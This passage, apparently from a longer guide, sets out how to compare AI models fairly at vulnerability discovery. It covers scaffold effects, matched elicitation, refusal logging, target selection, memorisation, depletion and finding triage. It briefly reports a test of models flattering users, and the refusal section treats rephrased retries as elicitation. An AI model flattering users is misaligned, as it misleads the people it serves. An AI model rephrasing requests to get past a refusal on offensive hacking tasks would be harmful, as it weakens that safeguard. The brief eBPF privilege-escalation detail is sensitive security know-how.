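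A crossed design runs every model in every scaffold, so five models and four scaffolds make 20 arms. It shows how the gap between models changes with the scaffold, and it includes the shared comparisons and an own-best comparison among the scaffolds tested. Its weak point is the average over scaffolds, which favours whichever model more of the chosen scaffolds happen to suit. Results from Li and colleagues on 63 hard command-line tasks show how much depends on the design:

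| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | +7.9 points |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | −12.7 points |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | −17.5 points |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% | −30.2 points |
| Each vendor's own | 49.2% | 55.6% | −6.3 points |
| Each model's best | 57.1% | 60.3% | −3.2 points |

GPT leads by an average of 13.1 points across the four shared scaffolds, or 7.4 without PI. When each model uses its own best scaffold, the gap is two tasks out of 63, with one counted run per task, so the result is close to a tie. Low spending doesn't explain Claude's poor result in PI, where its runs cost $20.28 per task and GPT's cost $4.66.

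### Model effect, scaffold effect and interaction

The smallest crossed design has two models and two scaffolds. The yields below are invented, and every arm has the same budget.

| | Basic scaffold | Advanced scaffold | Scaffold effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 bugs | 30 bugs | +20 |
| New model | 28 bugs | 34 bugs | +6 |
| Model effect | +18 | +4 | |

The average model effect is (18 + 4) / 2 = 11 bugs, and the average scaffold effect is (20 + 6) / 2 = 13. The interaction is the amount by which the model effect changes when the scaffold changes:

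I = (34 − 30) − (28 − 10) = −14

Subtracting the scaffold effects instead, 6 − 20, gives the same number. An interaction of zero would mean the new model found the same number of additional bugs over the old model in either scaffold. Here it is negative because the new model and the advanced scaffold partly do the same job. Perhaps the old model needs the scaffold to list which functions call each other, while the new model works this out from the code. A positive interaction would mean the advanced scaffold helps the new model more than the old one, for instance because only the new model can use a debugger well.

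Suppose the developer announces that the new model in the advanced scaffold found 24 more bugs than the old model in the basic one. The model accounts for 18 of those 24 if the developer upgrades it first and for 4 if the developer upgrades the scaffold first, and neither split is more correct.

*ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, reports a negative interaction between two scaffold additions. With the more capable models, either addition alone raised task success from near zero to about 55–60%, and using both gave little more.

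### Galea Curmi and Wilde's study

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on scaffolds in bug finding. In its October study, models searched about 150 files of a production program, codenamed Conduit, that passes requests to AI providers. Conduit's source code is public, but its bugs had not been published at the time, so the models could not have memorised reports of them.

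All the searches used DeepSec, an open-source scanner. It selects suspicious files by pattern matching, has an agent investigate them, and then has the same model recheck its findings. Galea Curmi and Wilde then merged duplicates, had a model from a different family review new findings, and required a working demonstration of each bug.

The first experiment ran each of 24 combinations of a model and a runner (the program that operates the agent's loop) twice. GLM-5.3 found the most security flaws, averaging 121 per run at $0.87 each. GPT-5.6 Luna found 105.5 at $0.11, GPT-5.5 found 86.5 at $1.25, and Claude Opus 5 found 76.5 at $1.34. False-report rates, which include unresolved reports, ranged from 5.5% to 34.5%. No combination came close to finding all 265 distinct flaws that the 24 found together. GLM-5.3's two runs found 60.4% of them.

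These figures are not a ranking of the models, because the GPT models used Codex, the Claude models used Claude Code's agent software, and reasoning settings also differed. Fifteen of the models shared a runner, mini-SWE-agent, which allows some fairer comparisons. In that runner, GLM-5.3 found 49.5 more flaws per run than GLM-5.1, but its runs cost about $105 each, compared with $71 for GLM-5.1.

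The second experiment tested four models with eight versions of the scaffold. The first version used a minimal prompt of a few sentences asking for vulnerabilities. The second used an engineered prompt with a table of vulnerability types and advice on avoiding false alarms. The other six added information about the code to the engineered prompt, such as project documents or a map of which functions call which. The researchers chose in advance the version with a map built by the code-analysis tool CodeQL as the main test. The table lists the models from weakest to strongest, with averages of two runs.

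| | Gemma-4-31B | GLM-5.1 | Composer-2.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws, minimal prompt | 13.0 | 30.5 | 72.5 | 80.0 |
| Flaws, engineered prompt | 21.0 | 71.5 | 91.5 | 86.5 |
| Flaws, engineered prompt and map | 25.5 | 42.0 | 87.0 | 80.0 |
| False reports, minimal prompt | 32.3% | 13.3% | 18.4% | 10.0% |
| False reports, engineered prompt | 20.8% | 28.4% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| False reports, engineered prompt and map | 32.9% | 29.4% | 18.3% | 5.3% |
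| Cost per run, minimal prompt | $0.12 | $13.30 | $6.40 | $99.70 |
| Cost per run, engineered prompt | $0.22 | $70.80 | $19.90 | $108.20 |
| Cost per run, engineered prompt and map | $0.25 | $24.10 | $5.10 | $107.30 |

The headline score weights each flaw by severity, from 2 points for low to 5 for critical. Replacing the minimal prompt with the engineered prompt and the map raised the score by 86% for Gemma, 36% for GLM, 20% for Composer and 2% for GPT-5.5. Galea Curmi and Wilde suggest that weaker models give shallow reviews unless the scaffold shows them how the code connects, while the strongest model gains little from that information.

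The steady decline from 86% to 2% comes partly from using percentages. In points, Gemma gained 46.5, GLM 42.5, Composer 50.5 and GPT-5.5 only 6. The three weaker models gained about the same amount, and Gemma's percentage is the largest because it started from the lowest score. The evidence for an interaction is GPT-5.5's much smaller gain.

The headline result also combines two changes, the engineered prompt and the map. The prompt alone helped all four models. Adding the map helped only Gemma, and GLM found 29.5 fewer flaws with it. The prompt-only runs came from the first experiment, and their budgets were not matched to those of the runs with the map. GLM's runs with the map cost about a third as much as its runs without it, so GLM may have found fewer flaws because it did less work, not because the map confused it.

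Galea Curmi and Wilde treat their results as approximate. They ran each condition only twice, and GLM found 29 flaws with the map in one run and 55 in the other. Most of the evidence comes from one codebase, but they repeated the map test on 21 known bugs in C and C++ programs. GLM and Composer each found two more bugs with the map, and Gemma and GPT-5.5 each found one more. This supports the claim that the map can help, but GPT-5.5 gained as much as Gemma. The reported costs exclude the shared review and confirmation work.

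A shared tool can amount to a different treatment for each model, because models may use it at different rates. In one of the other scaffold versions, the agent could query the map on demand. GPT-5.5 did so in every batch of files, while Gemma did so in only 3 of 32 batches in each run.

### Why there is no single model effect

In this data, GPT-5.5's uplift over GLM-5.1 is 49.5 flaws with the minimal prompt, 15 with the engineered prompt and 38 with the map added. GPT-5.5 leads Composer by 7.5 flaws with the minimal prompt but trails it by 5 with the engineered one. Each difference is correct for its own scaffold, so a claim about the "model effect" is incomplete without the name of the scaffold.

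Averaging the differences may give a number that doesn't describe any real situation. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports an extreme case from a test of whether models flatter users. One scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, for an average gain of 1 point.

Galea Curmi and Wilde tested each model with eight versions of its scaffold. With its best version, Composer found 91.5 flaws and its runs cost about $20, while GPT-5.5 found 91 with its best version and its runs cost about $120. These figures are more useful to a buyer than an average over all eight versions, though both counts are probably a little high because each is the best of eight.

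Stronger models do not always depend less on the scaffold. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, then tested five models in three scaffolds on general research tasks. On the harder tasks, the most capable Anthropic model in the study, Claude Opus 4.7, gained the most, scoring 56% in the simplest scaffold and 84% in the best. Those figures leave out runs that failed because of a software fault affecting Anthropic's models, and counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different tools, so the agent's structure may not explain the whole gap.

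### SWE-Test and the coding leaderboard

*SWE-Test* measures the ability to work out an input that makes a program take a particular path through its code, which is required for bug hunting. Its 60 tasks come from real C and C++ programs. In the version below, the agent could check how close each attempt came.

| Model | Claude Code | Terminus 2 | Model vendor's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 10.0% | Not tested |
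| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.0% | 20.7% | Not tested |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.0% | 3.7% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 23.3% | 1.7% | Not tested |

DeepSeek and Kimi tie in Claude Code but are 17 points apart in Terminus 2, a general-purpose scaffold. GLM-5.2 leads in Claude Code and DeepSeek leads in Terminus 2. Kimi and Qwen did better in their vendors' own scaffolds than in Terminus 2, but both did more than twice as well in Claude Code, a competitor's scaffold. An evaluator who assumed that each model did best in its vendor's scaffold would have underrated both. Each model had one attempt per task, and some model-scaffold pairs had fewer than 60 valid attempts, so the small differences mean little.

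Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before acting, also affects results. With feedback, GLM-5.1 in Claude Code solved 25.0% of tasks at low effort, 28.3% at medium and 38.3% at high. High effort would have moved it from last place in the table to second. Without feedback, its rate fell from 6.7% at low effort to 3.3% at medium, then rose to 18.3% at high. Settings with the same name are not reliably comparable across products, since "high" in one scaffold may allow far more thinking than "high" in another. Evaluators should record the reasoning tokens used as well as the setting.

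Public leaderboards mix models and scaffolds in the same way. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed SWE-bench Verified, where agents try to fix 500 real software problems. Among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points. The gap was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored between 33.6% and 63.4% across nine scaffolds. Among scaffolds that appeared with at least two models, the median gap between the best and worst model was 12.0 points. Both medians are larger than the 8.8-point range of the leaderboard's top thirty entries.

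Liu and colleagues also fitted a formula that adds a scaffold effect to a model effect:

score = μ + α(scaffold) + β(model)

Here μ is a baseline, α is the amount each scaffold adds to it, and β is the amount each model adds. The scaffold effects spanned 37.6 points and the model effects 47.9, so changing the scaffold moved scores about as much as changing the model. The formula's close fit (R² = 0.989) is only weak evidence that interactions hardly matter, because it has 16 adjustable numbers for 20 data points. When Liu and colleagues tested nine interactions directly, six were statistically significant, and in two cases the better scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the worse one with GPT-4o.

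The teams chose their own models and scaffolds, so these are not controlled experiments. A skilled team may have both picked a strong model and tuned it well. Only 61 of the 134 entries had a usable label for their model.

### Equal elicitation

Elicitation is the work of prompting, equipping and tuning a model so that a test shows what it can do. Unequal elicitation is easy to overlook because it happens before the study starts. According to Starace, the evaluation group METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its best-known study and did less tuning for the others.

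An evaluator should give each arm the same number of tuning hours and the same spending limit, and log both. The same engineers should alternate between the arms, because lessons from the first model help with the second. The scaffolds also have to start at the same level of development. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models could improve scaffolds automatically. On command-line tasks, the improvements captured on average 31% of the possible gain when the starting scaffold did not work at all, but only 2% when it was already a good agent. The same number of tuning hours can therefore improve a neglected scaffold much more than a polished one. If one arm begins with a year of earlier prompt work, the other needs extra time to catch up.

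Tuning needs programs that are not in the study, because engineers may otherwise unintentionally write hints about particular bugs into the prompt. Ursekar and colleagues divided their tasks into three groups. The tuner saw detailed results for the first group and only an overall score for the second, and the third stayed hidden until the tuner had submitted a final scaffold. In 115 of 162 runs, the final score on the hidden tasks was below the best score on the second group, so an evaluator who reported the second group's score would usually have overstated the result.

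Before the main study, the evaluator should freeze the prompts, tools, reasoning settings and model versions, and store a dated copy. If a tool breaks later, the evaluator should repair it for both arms and rerun them.

Tuning one scaffold on the new model and then using it for the old one does not elicit the two models equally. On three of the four tasks that Ursekar and colleagues used, scaffolds tuned on one model kept only part of their gain when other models used them. A better plan is to tune one scaffold for each model and then run both models in both scaffolds. This takes only four arms and gives two comparisons in which the models share a scaffold, plus one in which each model uses the scaffold tuned for it. If the new model wins even in the scaffold tuned for the old one, tuning is unlikely to explain its lead.

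### Recording refusals

A model that refuses a task can look incapable of it. *Beyond Success Rate* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 0% on a set of hacking challenges because it refused in all 117 attempts before using any tools. The same model earned 88.4% of the points on a defensive task that involved investigating a recorded attack.

GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of the 117 attempts and succeeded in the other 11. Its score is 9.4% if refusals count as failures and 100% if they are excluded. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, Sol scored 87.2%, which neither earlier figure estimated well. Verification may not explain the whole change, because the runs took place at different times and a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored lower after verification. Still, rerunning all the tasks with fewer restrictions is the best way to estimate what a model could do without refusals.

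For each stopped run, evaluators should log whether the model refused, the provider's filter blocked it, or a technical fault stopped it. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tests models on biological risks, counts refusals and filter blocks separately. The two matter for different decisions, since someone who stole a model would escape the provider's filter but still face the model's refusals. The log should also include the stage the run had reached, the tokens spent, the account's access level and any fallback model that took over.

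*Beyond Success Rate* flagged a reply as a refusal if it contained a typical apology or policy phrase and used no tool, or if the provider reported a block. This check would miss a model that skips the dangerous step without saying so, so someone should read a sample of the unflagged failed runs. The scaffold also ended a run at the first refusal it detected, although many real users would rephrase the request and try again. Rephrasing is a form of elicitation, so the evaluator should set the same number of retries for both arms in advance.

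## Choosing the target code and the known bugs

The choice of code can decide a comparison even when both models have equal budgets and well-tuned scaffolds. In DeepBinary, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 would have tied if the evaluators had left out three of the twelve Windows components.

### Published bugs, planted bugs and live code

| | Published bugs | Planted bugs | Live code |
|---|---|---|---|
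| What the arms search | Old versions of programs, with bugs that people have since reported and fixed | Code in which somebody has deliberately put flaws | Current code with bugs that nobody has reported |
| Risk of memorisation | High | Low while the bugs stay secret, high afterwards | Low, but not zero |
| Realism | High, though simple bugs tend to reach publication first | Usually lower | Highest |
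| Is the true total known? | No, only the published part | Only the planted part | No |

A model can report a published bug from memory if its training data included the advisory, the patch or a blog post about it. In a comparison between generations, this usually favours the newer model, because its more recent training data covers more of the bugs. The safest published bugs are those disclosed after the training cutoff of every model in the comparison, though the next model's training data may well include them.

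Published bugs are convenient because they have fixes. A grader can run the same input on the program before and after the fix and check whether the results differ.

With planted bugs, the evaluator knows how many each arm missed. But many of the public collections are old. Juliet, a suite of synthetic test programs, dates from 2012 or earlier, so current models have very probably seen it in training. Small synthetic programs are also too simple. *HoF-Bench* points out that in production code, a reviewer often has to follow data across several files or find the configuration setting that switches a check on. Planting new bugs in a real program avoids this, but the program will also have natural bugs, and reports of those are not false alarms.

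The announcements claim that a model finds bugs nobody knew about, and only live code can test that claim. On live code, the evaluator can compare how many bugs each arm found, but can't say what share of the bugs either arm found without estimating how many remain.

Memory may help a model find bugs even in live code. flyingpenguin's *Mythos Glasswing board brief* (2026), a hostile critique of Anthropic, argues that Mythos Preview recalled its famous FreeBSD bug instead of discovering it. According to the brief, the model's training data included a 2007 fix for the same shared code, which FreeBSD had never applied. That would not prove that the model used the fix, since the overflow is simple enough to spot by reading the function. But developers often copy code between programs, so evaluators should check whether a related project fixed a "new" bug years ago.

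The main result behind a claim about zero-days should come from live code. Published bugs make a good second test because they take little effort to grade and other teams can repeat the work.

### How much to tell the model

Tests also differ in how much help they give. From least to most:

| The arm receives | What it still has to do |
|---|---|
| The whole repository | Choose where to look, notice the flaw and explain it |
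| The right file | Notice the flaw among hundreds or thousands of lines |
| The right function | Decide whether a short piece of code is flawed, and how |
| A description of the flaw, or of the rule it breaks | Confirm the flaw and work out an input that triggers it |

In the April 2026 tests by Semgrep, most models did much better with only the faulty function than with the whole file. This table counts the runs, out of eight, in which the model's main finding was at least partly right:

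| Model | OpenBSD file | OpenBSD function | FreeBSD file | FreeBSD function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Opus and Gemini differ by eight runs in one column and by none in the other three. Both failed on the whole files and succeeded on the FreeBSD function, so those three tests were too hard or too easy to separate them.

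The whole-file scores also depend on counting only the main finding. On the FreeBSD file, Opus named the right function in seven of its eight runs, but only after reporting a different bug. Qwen 3.6-plus, an open model, did the same in seven runs on the OpenBSD file. A security team that reads every finding would have seen the right function in each of those runs. By contrast, in one run on the OpenBSD function, DeepSeek R1 mentioned every component of the flaw but concluded that the code was safe.

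*Will It Mythos?* (2026), from the blog I've done some things, argues that naming the file is realistic rather than a hint, because auditors normally go through every file in a project. Auditors do work this way, but they also pay to search the files without bugs. In *HoF-Bench*, four passes by GPT-5.6 Luna over the files containing 95 known bugs cost $128, or about $0.34 per bug per pass. If the model had to search 1,000 sets of files at that price to reach one bug, a pass would cost about $340. The other 999 sets would also produce false alarms that somebody would have to read.

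All arms should get the same amount of help, and that amount should match the claim being tested. For a claim about autonomous discovery, the models should have to search the whole repository. If a pilot shows that every model fails at this level, the evaluator can add an easier one, such as giving the models the right file, and report the uplift at each level separately.

### Anthropic's logic-bug study

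Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) measured the effect of a strong hint. A logic bug makes a program break one of its own rules, called invariants. Such bugs rarely cause a crash, so a tool like AddressSanitizer doesn't detect them.

One of the study's finds, in the Linux kernel, is a good example of a logic bug. The kernel accepts small programs from users and runs them only after the eBPF verifier has checked that they are safe. The verifier relied on the rule that a certain pointer could never be zero, but it applied the rule to a comparison of only 32 bits. A nonzero 64-bit address can have zeros in all of its lower 32 bits, so the verifier approved programs that read memory unsafely. Antipov (2026) reports in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* that the bug dated from 2020 and let a local user gain higher privileges.

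Anthropic's team compared techniques on 21 logic bugs published between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression tools zstd and Brotli. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the rules. Claude Mythos 5 received the unpatched source code and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. A run succeeded if one of its inputs gave different results on the patched and unpatched versions. The team ran each technique three times per bug and counted the bug as found if any run succeeded.

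In the blind condition, the model had to infer the program's rules from the code. In the informed condition, it also received the rule that the bug violated.

| Technique | How it works | Found blind | Found informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | An agent reads the code, guesses at flaws and tests its guesses | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | The model tries to prove the code correct, and a failed step points to a possible bug | 8 | 21 |
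| Symbolic execution | The model directs an engine that calculates which inputs lead to which behaviour | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing | A fuzzer runs with checks written by the model | 0 | 1 |

The hint nearly doubled the score for code review and more than doubled it for proofs. It also changed which technique came first, although a lead of one bug, or even three, means little in a set of 21. The model found the 13 bugs credited to symbolic execution while reading the source code, and the engine confirmed only two of them.

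The team then gave nine models the blind code-review task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Antipov reports 13 for Claude Opus 5.5. This is the right way to measure uplift between models because the technique, targets and number of attempts stayed the same. The increase from 1 to 15 bugs is large even for a small test, but the difference between 13 and 15 could easily be luck.

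Memory might explain part of the progress. When the researchers asked each model about all 21 bugs without showing it any source code, the newer models recalled some of them. But memory can't explain everything. Mythos 5 found nine more bugs in code review once it had the broken rule, so it evidently could not recall those nine before. To score at all, a model also needed an input that triggered the bug, and a vague recollection of an advisory is not enough to produce one.

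If such a check shows that any arm can recall a bug, an evaluator can remove that bug from every arm's score. Suppose a new model finds 15 of 21 bugs and an old one finds 5. The new model can recall four of the bugs it found, and the old model also found one of those four. Removing the four leaves the new model with 11 of 17 and the old one with 4, which cuts the lead from 48 percentage points to 41. This may be too strict, because the new model might have found the four anyway. It may also be too lenient, because a model that can't recall a bug when asked might still recognise it in the code. A useful second check is to compare each model's success rate on bugs published before and after its training data ends.

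The study also shows how incomplete a list of published bugs can be. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the runs found 316 bugs besides the 21 in the benchmark. Of these, 189 were already known or fixed, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127. None of the 316 count toward the benchmark score, so a model that found only 5 of the 21 could in principle have found more real bugs in total than a model that found 15.

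### Test sets built from one system's finds

Evaluators who want realistic bugs often start with the ones that an AI system has already found. This gives that system an advantage.

Suppose Model A finds 40 bugs in a program and Model B finds 80, with 20 in common (these numbers are invented). On a test set made of A's finds, A scores 40 out of 40 and B scores 20 out of 40. On a test set made of B's finds, B scores 100% and A scores 25%. Model B is twice as productive, yet the first test shows it doing half as well. In general, B's score on A's finds is:

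score of B = |A ∩ B| / |A|

where A and B now stand for the sets of bugs that the models found. The 60 bugs that only B found don't appear anywhere in the formula.

A's perfect score is also misleading, because A would probably miss some of its own bugs if it searched again. In *HoF-Bench*, a single pass found on average 68% of what the same model found in four passes.

The fairest test set comes from a source outside the comparison, such as human researchers or a third system. Another option is to have each arm search the same code on the same budget, then combine the confirmed bugs they found. In the example, the combined set has 100 bugs, of which A found 40 and B found 80.

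#### HoF-Bench

AISLE built *HoF-Bench* from 95 of the 287 published vulnerabilities that its own AI system had found at the time. The 95 come from eight of the 78 affected projects, including OpenSSL, curl and the medical records system OpenEMR. The researchers kept projects with at least five of the vulnerabilities and a single version in which they could confirm the bugs, so the benchmark leans towards code where AISLE's system did well.

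Ten inexpensive models ran in one fixed scaffold. Each model received the one to seven files involved in the bug, with a median of 911 lines, but no description of the flaw. It made four passes with a security briefing about the code and four without. An AI judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, gave credit only when a report identified the right code path, cause, attack condition and impact.

GPT-5.6 Luna did best, with 65 of the 95 bugs after four passes. Six of the ten models found at least 50. Results differed widely by language (these are for the passes with the briefing):

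| Language | Bugs | Found by the median model | Found by the best model | Missed by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 81% | 100% | 0 |
| PHP | 26 | 63% | 73% | 2 |
| C | 45 | 31% | 62% | 9 |

The kind of bug doesn't explain this. Among bugs in authorisation and authentication, the one broad class that occurred in all three languages, an average of 8.1 models found each JavaScript bug, compared with 5.8 for PHP and 3.0 for C. A model tested on JavaScript will therefore look far better than the same model tested on C. The researchers suspect that this is because the evidence for a flaw in the C programs often lies outside the files that the model receives.

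The benchmark can compare cheap models with one another, and it gives good evidence that they can recognise most of these bugs when given the right files. It can't show how close they come to a frontier model, because no frontier model searched for the bugs. It also doesn't measure false alarms, since every task contains a known bug and nobody checked the remaining reports, which could be nonsense or real bugs that AISLE had missed. The bugs were public, so some models may have learned about them in training.

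One pass by each of four models found an expected 68 bugs, slightly more than the 65 from four passes by the best model. The models miss different bugs, so a set of known bugs drawn from any one model's finds will underrate the others.

#### Will It Mythos?

"I've done some things" describes a much smaller benchmark that tested whether other models could find nine bugs Mythos Preview had found. Each model got the vulnerable file, some basic tools and one run per bug.

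Bugs in this set had to be public, and few of the bugs Mythos Preview has found are. Help Net Security counts 88 published advisories out of 23,019 candidate bugs. The published bugs are probably easier than the rest on average, because simple bugs take less time to confirm and fix. The blogger also kept a bug only if Claude Opus 4.7 could understand it when pointed straight at it. This sensibly removes broken test cases, but it also removes bugs too subtle for Opus, where Mythos Preview's advantage might be greatest.

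The scores are hard to compare. GPT-5.5 Pro topped the table with two finds in four cases, but it used up its $100 budget before reaching the other five. Gemma 4, a small open model, found four of the nine, the same as GPT-5.5. But its server kept crashing, which gave it extra attempts. In one of them, it found a hard bug that only Opus had found before. The Claude models also ran in Claude Code, while the others used a simpler scaffold. The blogger admits most of this and writes that the data are sparse and prove nothing.

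Even so, the benchmark shows that public models given the right file can find some of the bugs Mythos Preview found, but miss many others. It doesn't measure Mythos Preview's lead, because that model was never run on it. Mythos Preview's implied score is nine out of nine only because the benchmark consists of bugs it had already found.

### Depletion and the curl scan

When one tool has searched a program and the maintainers have fixed the bugs it found, the next tool has fewer left to find, especially easy ones. This depletion can make a better tool look worse.

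Suppose a program has 50 easy bugs and 50 hard ones. An old tool has a 90% chance of finding each easy bug and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. A new tool is equally good at easy bugs but has a 30% chance of finding each hard one. The old tool searches first, and the maintainers fix everything it finds, which leaves about 5 easy bugs and 45 hard ones.

| | Old tool finds | New tool finds |
|---|---|---|
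| Original code | 50 | 60 |
| Code after the fixes | 9 | 18 |

In a fair comparison, both tools search the original code, and the new tool does modestly better, finding 60 bugs to the old tool's 50. If someone compares the new tool's results on the fixed code with the old tool's results on the original code, the new tool appears worse, with 18 bugs to 50. If both tools search the fixed code, the new tool finds 18 bugs to the old tool's 9 and appears twice as good.

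The best-known real case is curl, a program for transferring data that runs on more than twenty billion devices and systems. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, agreed to a scan by Mythos and received the report on 6 May 2026. Many people have cited the result as evidence that the model was overrated. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the report covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team spent several hours checking these and accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs without security consequences, with hardly any false alarms.

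In the previous eight to ten months, scans with other AI tools, such as AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security, had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos was mainly marketing, and he saw no evidence that it found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools. But he also wrote that the earlier tools naturally found more, since they "had many more and easier bugs to find".

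Stenberg's numbers can't support a ranking, because Mythos searched code that several AI tools had already searched, and nobody ran one of those tools again on the same version for comparison. Someone else with access to Mythos ran the scan for Stenberg and sent him the report.

Depletion is probably not the whole explanation, because curl still had bugs. Stenberg later announced that version 8.23.0, due on 14 October, would fix one high-severity vulnerability and 21 less serious ones. Some of these may have entered the code after May. The scan missed any that were already there, though a single scan by any model would miss many vulnerabilities.

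The simplest remedy is to have all arms search the same version in parallel, without seeing each other's results. The evaluator can still report an urgent bug to the maintainers straight away, as long as the other arms keep working on their frozen, offline copies. For curl, this would have meant running Mythos and, say, Codex Security on the same commit with the same budget.

If the models can't search in parallel, for instance because a maintainer accepts only one scan at a time and fixes the bugs in between, the evaluator can randomise which model goes first. With 20 programs, Model A would go first on ten chosen at random and Model B on the other ten. The first searches give a fair comparison on average, since each model works on code the other hasn't searched. The second searches show what each model adds after the other, which is useful to a buyer considering both.

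A third option is to use a version of the code from before the earlier scans, as *HoF-Bench* does for curl and seven other projects. This restores the easy bugs but risks memorisation, because their fixes are now public and may have been in newer models' training data.

### Drawing up the list of targets

The evaluator should finish the following steps before any arm starts searching.

1. Write down the sampling frame, which is the full list of programs that the result should apply to. Anthropic's thousand or so OSS-Fuzz projects are one such list. Results from it apply to open-source code that people already fuzz, and may not hold for a bank's web applications.

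2. Write the exclusion rule. It might exclude programs that don't build within an hour in a standard environment, and those whose maintainers refuse AI-assisted reports. Publish the number of programs that each part of the rule removes. Dropping a program later because neither model found anything in it would inflate the average for both models.

3. Divide the remaining programs into groups, or strata, by language and by past scrutiny. For scrutiny, record the years of fuzzing, any paid audits and any AI scans in the past year. Curl would go in the most heavily searched group. Then draw programs at random within each group, so that neither model's supporters can pick them.

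4. Weight the groups when averaging. Suppose C programs make up 20% of the frame and the uplift there is 2 bugs per program, while JavaScript programs make up 80% and the uplift is 6. If the study tests equal numbers of each, the plain average is 4, but the average for the whole frame is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.2. Report the groups separately as well, because a buyer with only C code should expect about 2.

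5. Fix one commit per program, together with its build settings and the versions of the libraries it uses. Remove the version history, which may contain later fixes, and cut off internet access during the runs. The *Will It Mythos?* test removed the history but left the network on, so its models could have looked up the answers, though the blogger saw no sign that they did.

6. Ask every model what it knows about bugs in each program, without showing it the code, and keep the answers. Search the public record for fixes to shared code in related projects. Then date and store the final list where nobody can change it unnoticed.

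## Counting and checking the findings

Which arm wins can depend on how the findings are counted. For example, Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, compared two tools that look for bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines, and Big Sleep is an AI agent that now reviews new code once a day and writes test cases for the bugs it finds. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) took the results from April to September in Chrome's bug tracker and narrowed the count in stages.

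| What counts | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every report | 316 | 441 | Big Sleep, by 40% |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 | Fuzzilli, by 87% |
| Labelled vulnerabilities, without duplicates and unactionable reports | 37 | 45 | Big Sleep, by 22% |

The first row overstates Big Sleep's results, because many of its early reports concerned V8's configuration and described real bugs with little effect on security. The second row overstates Fuzzilli's results, because it includes many duplicates. A Fuzzilli report from 11 May shows how Clusterfuzz, the software that files and sorts the crashes, can miss a duplicate. Clusterfuzz opened the report and closed it the same day because the test case no longer crashed V8. Most likely, an earlier report described the same flaw, and the fix for it also stopped the second test case from crashing V8. Clusterfuzz had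 not matched the two reports because it compares stack traces (lists of the functions running at the moment of the crash), and theirs differed slightly.

For the last row, Groß counted a report only if nobody had marked it as a duplicate or as intended behaviour, and at least one fix referred to it. This rule can also go wrong, since a real vulnerability that disappears in an unrelated rewrite never gets its own fix. Groß calls the result roughly a tie. The comparison isn't compute-matched, because Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines and nobody has tuned either tool for its cost per bug.

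Groß also gives two figures for how many vulnerabilities both tools found. The overlap is 25% among the reports in the tracker, but roughly 60% in separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023. He warns that the tracker method tends to underestimate the overlap. This is likely because both tools search live code, so once developers fix a bug that one tool reported, the other can no longer find it. The experiments estimate what each tool could have found, so the 60% figure is more useful to a team thinking of switching one tool off. The remaining tool would eventually catch some of the bugs that the other would have reported first, but the team would still miss a good number that only the switched-off tool can find.

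### From reports to confirmed findings

Triage should start by pooling the reports from all arms and merging those with the same root cause. DeepBinary counts two reports as one finding if a single minimal fix would repair both, and this rule works well here. A reviewer can test this by fixing the first bug and rerunning the input for the second. Crash location is a poor substitute, since one flaw can crash the program in several places and two flaws can crash it in the same shared function. If both arms found a flaw, both get credit. The evaluator should also decide in advance how to count one mistake copied into ten functions, because counting it ten times rewards whichever arm lists every copy.

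Next, the evaluator hides which arm wrote each report. Reviewers who know that a report came from the famous new model may give it the benefit of the doubt. Models have recognisable writing styles, so removing the model's name isn't enough. It is safer to put every report into the same short form, with the location, cause, triggering input and claimed effect, and then shuffle the reports. Whoever does this must not fill gaps in a weak report.

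Two people should then judge each finding separately. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, had two experienced programmers label 50 warnings from a code scanner as real or false. They agreed on 43, or 86%. But two people who each labelled about half the warnings as real would agree about half the time even if they were guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

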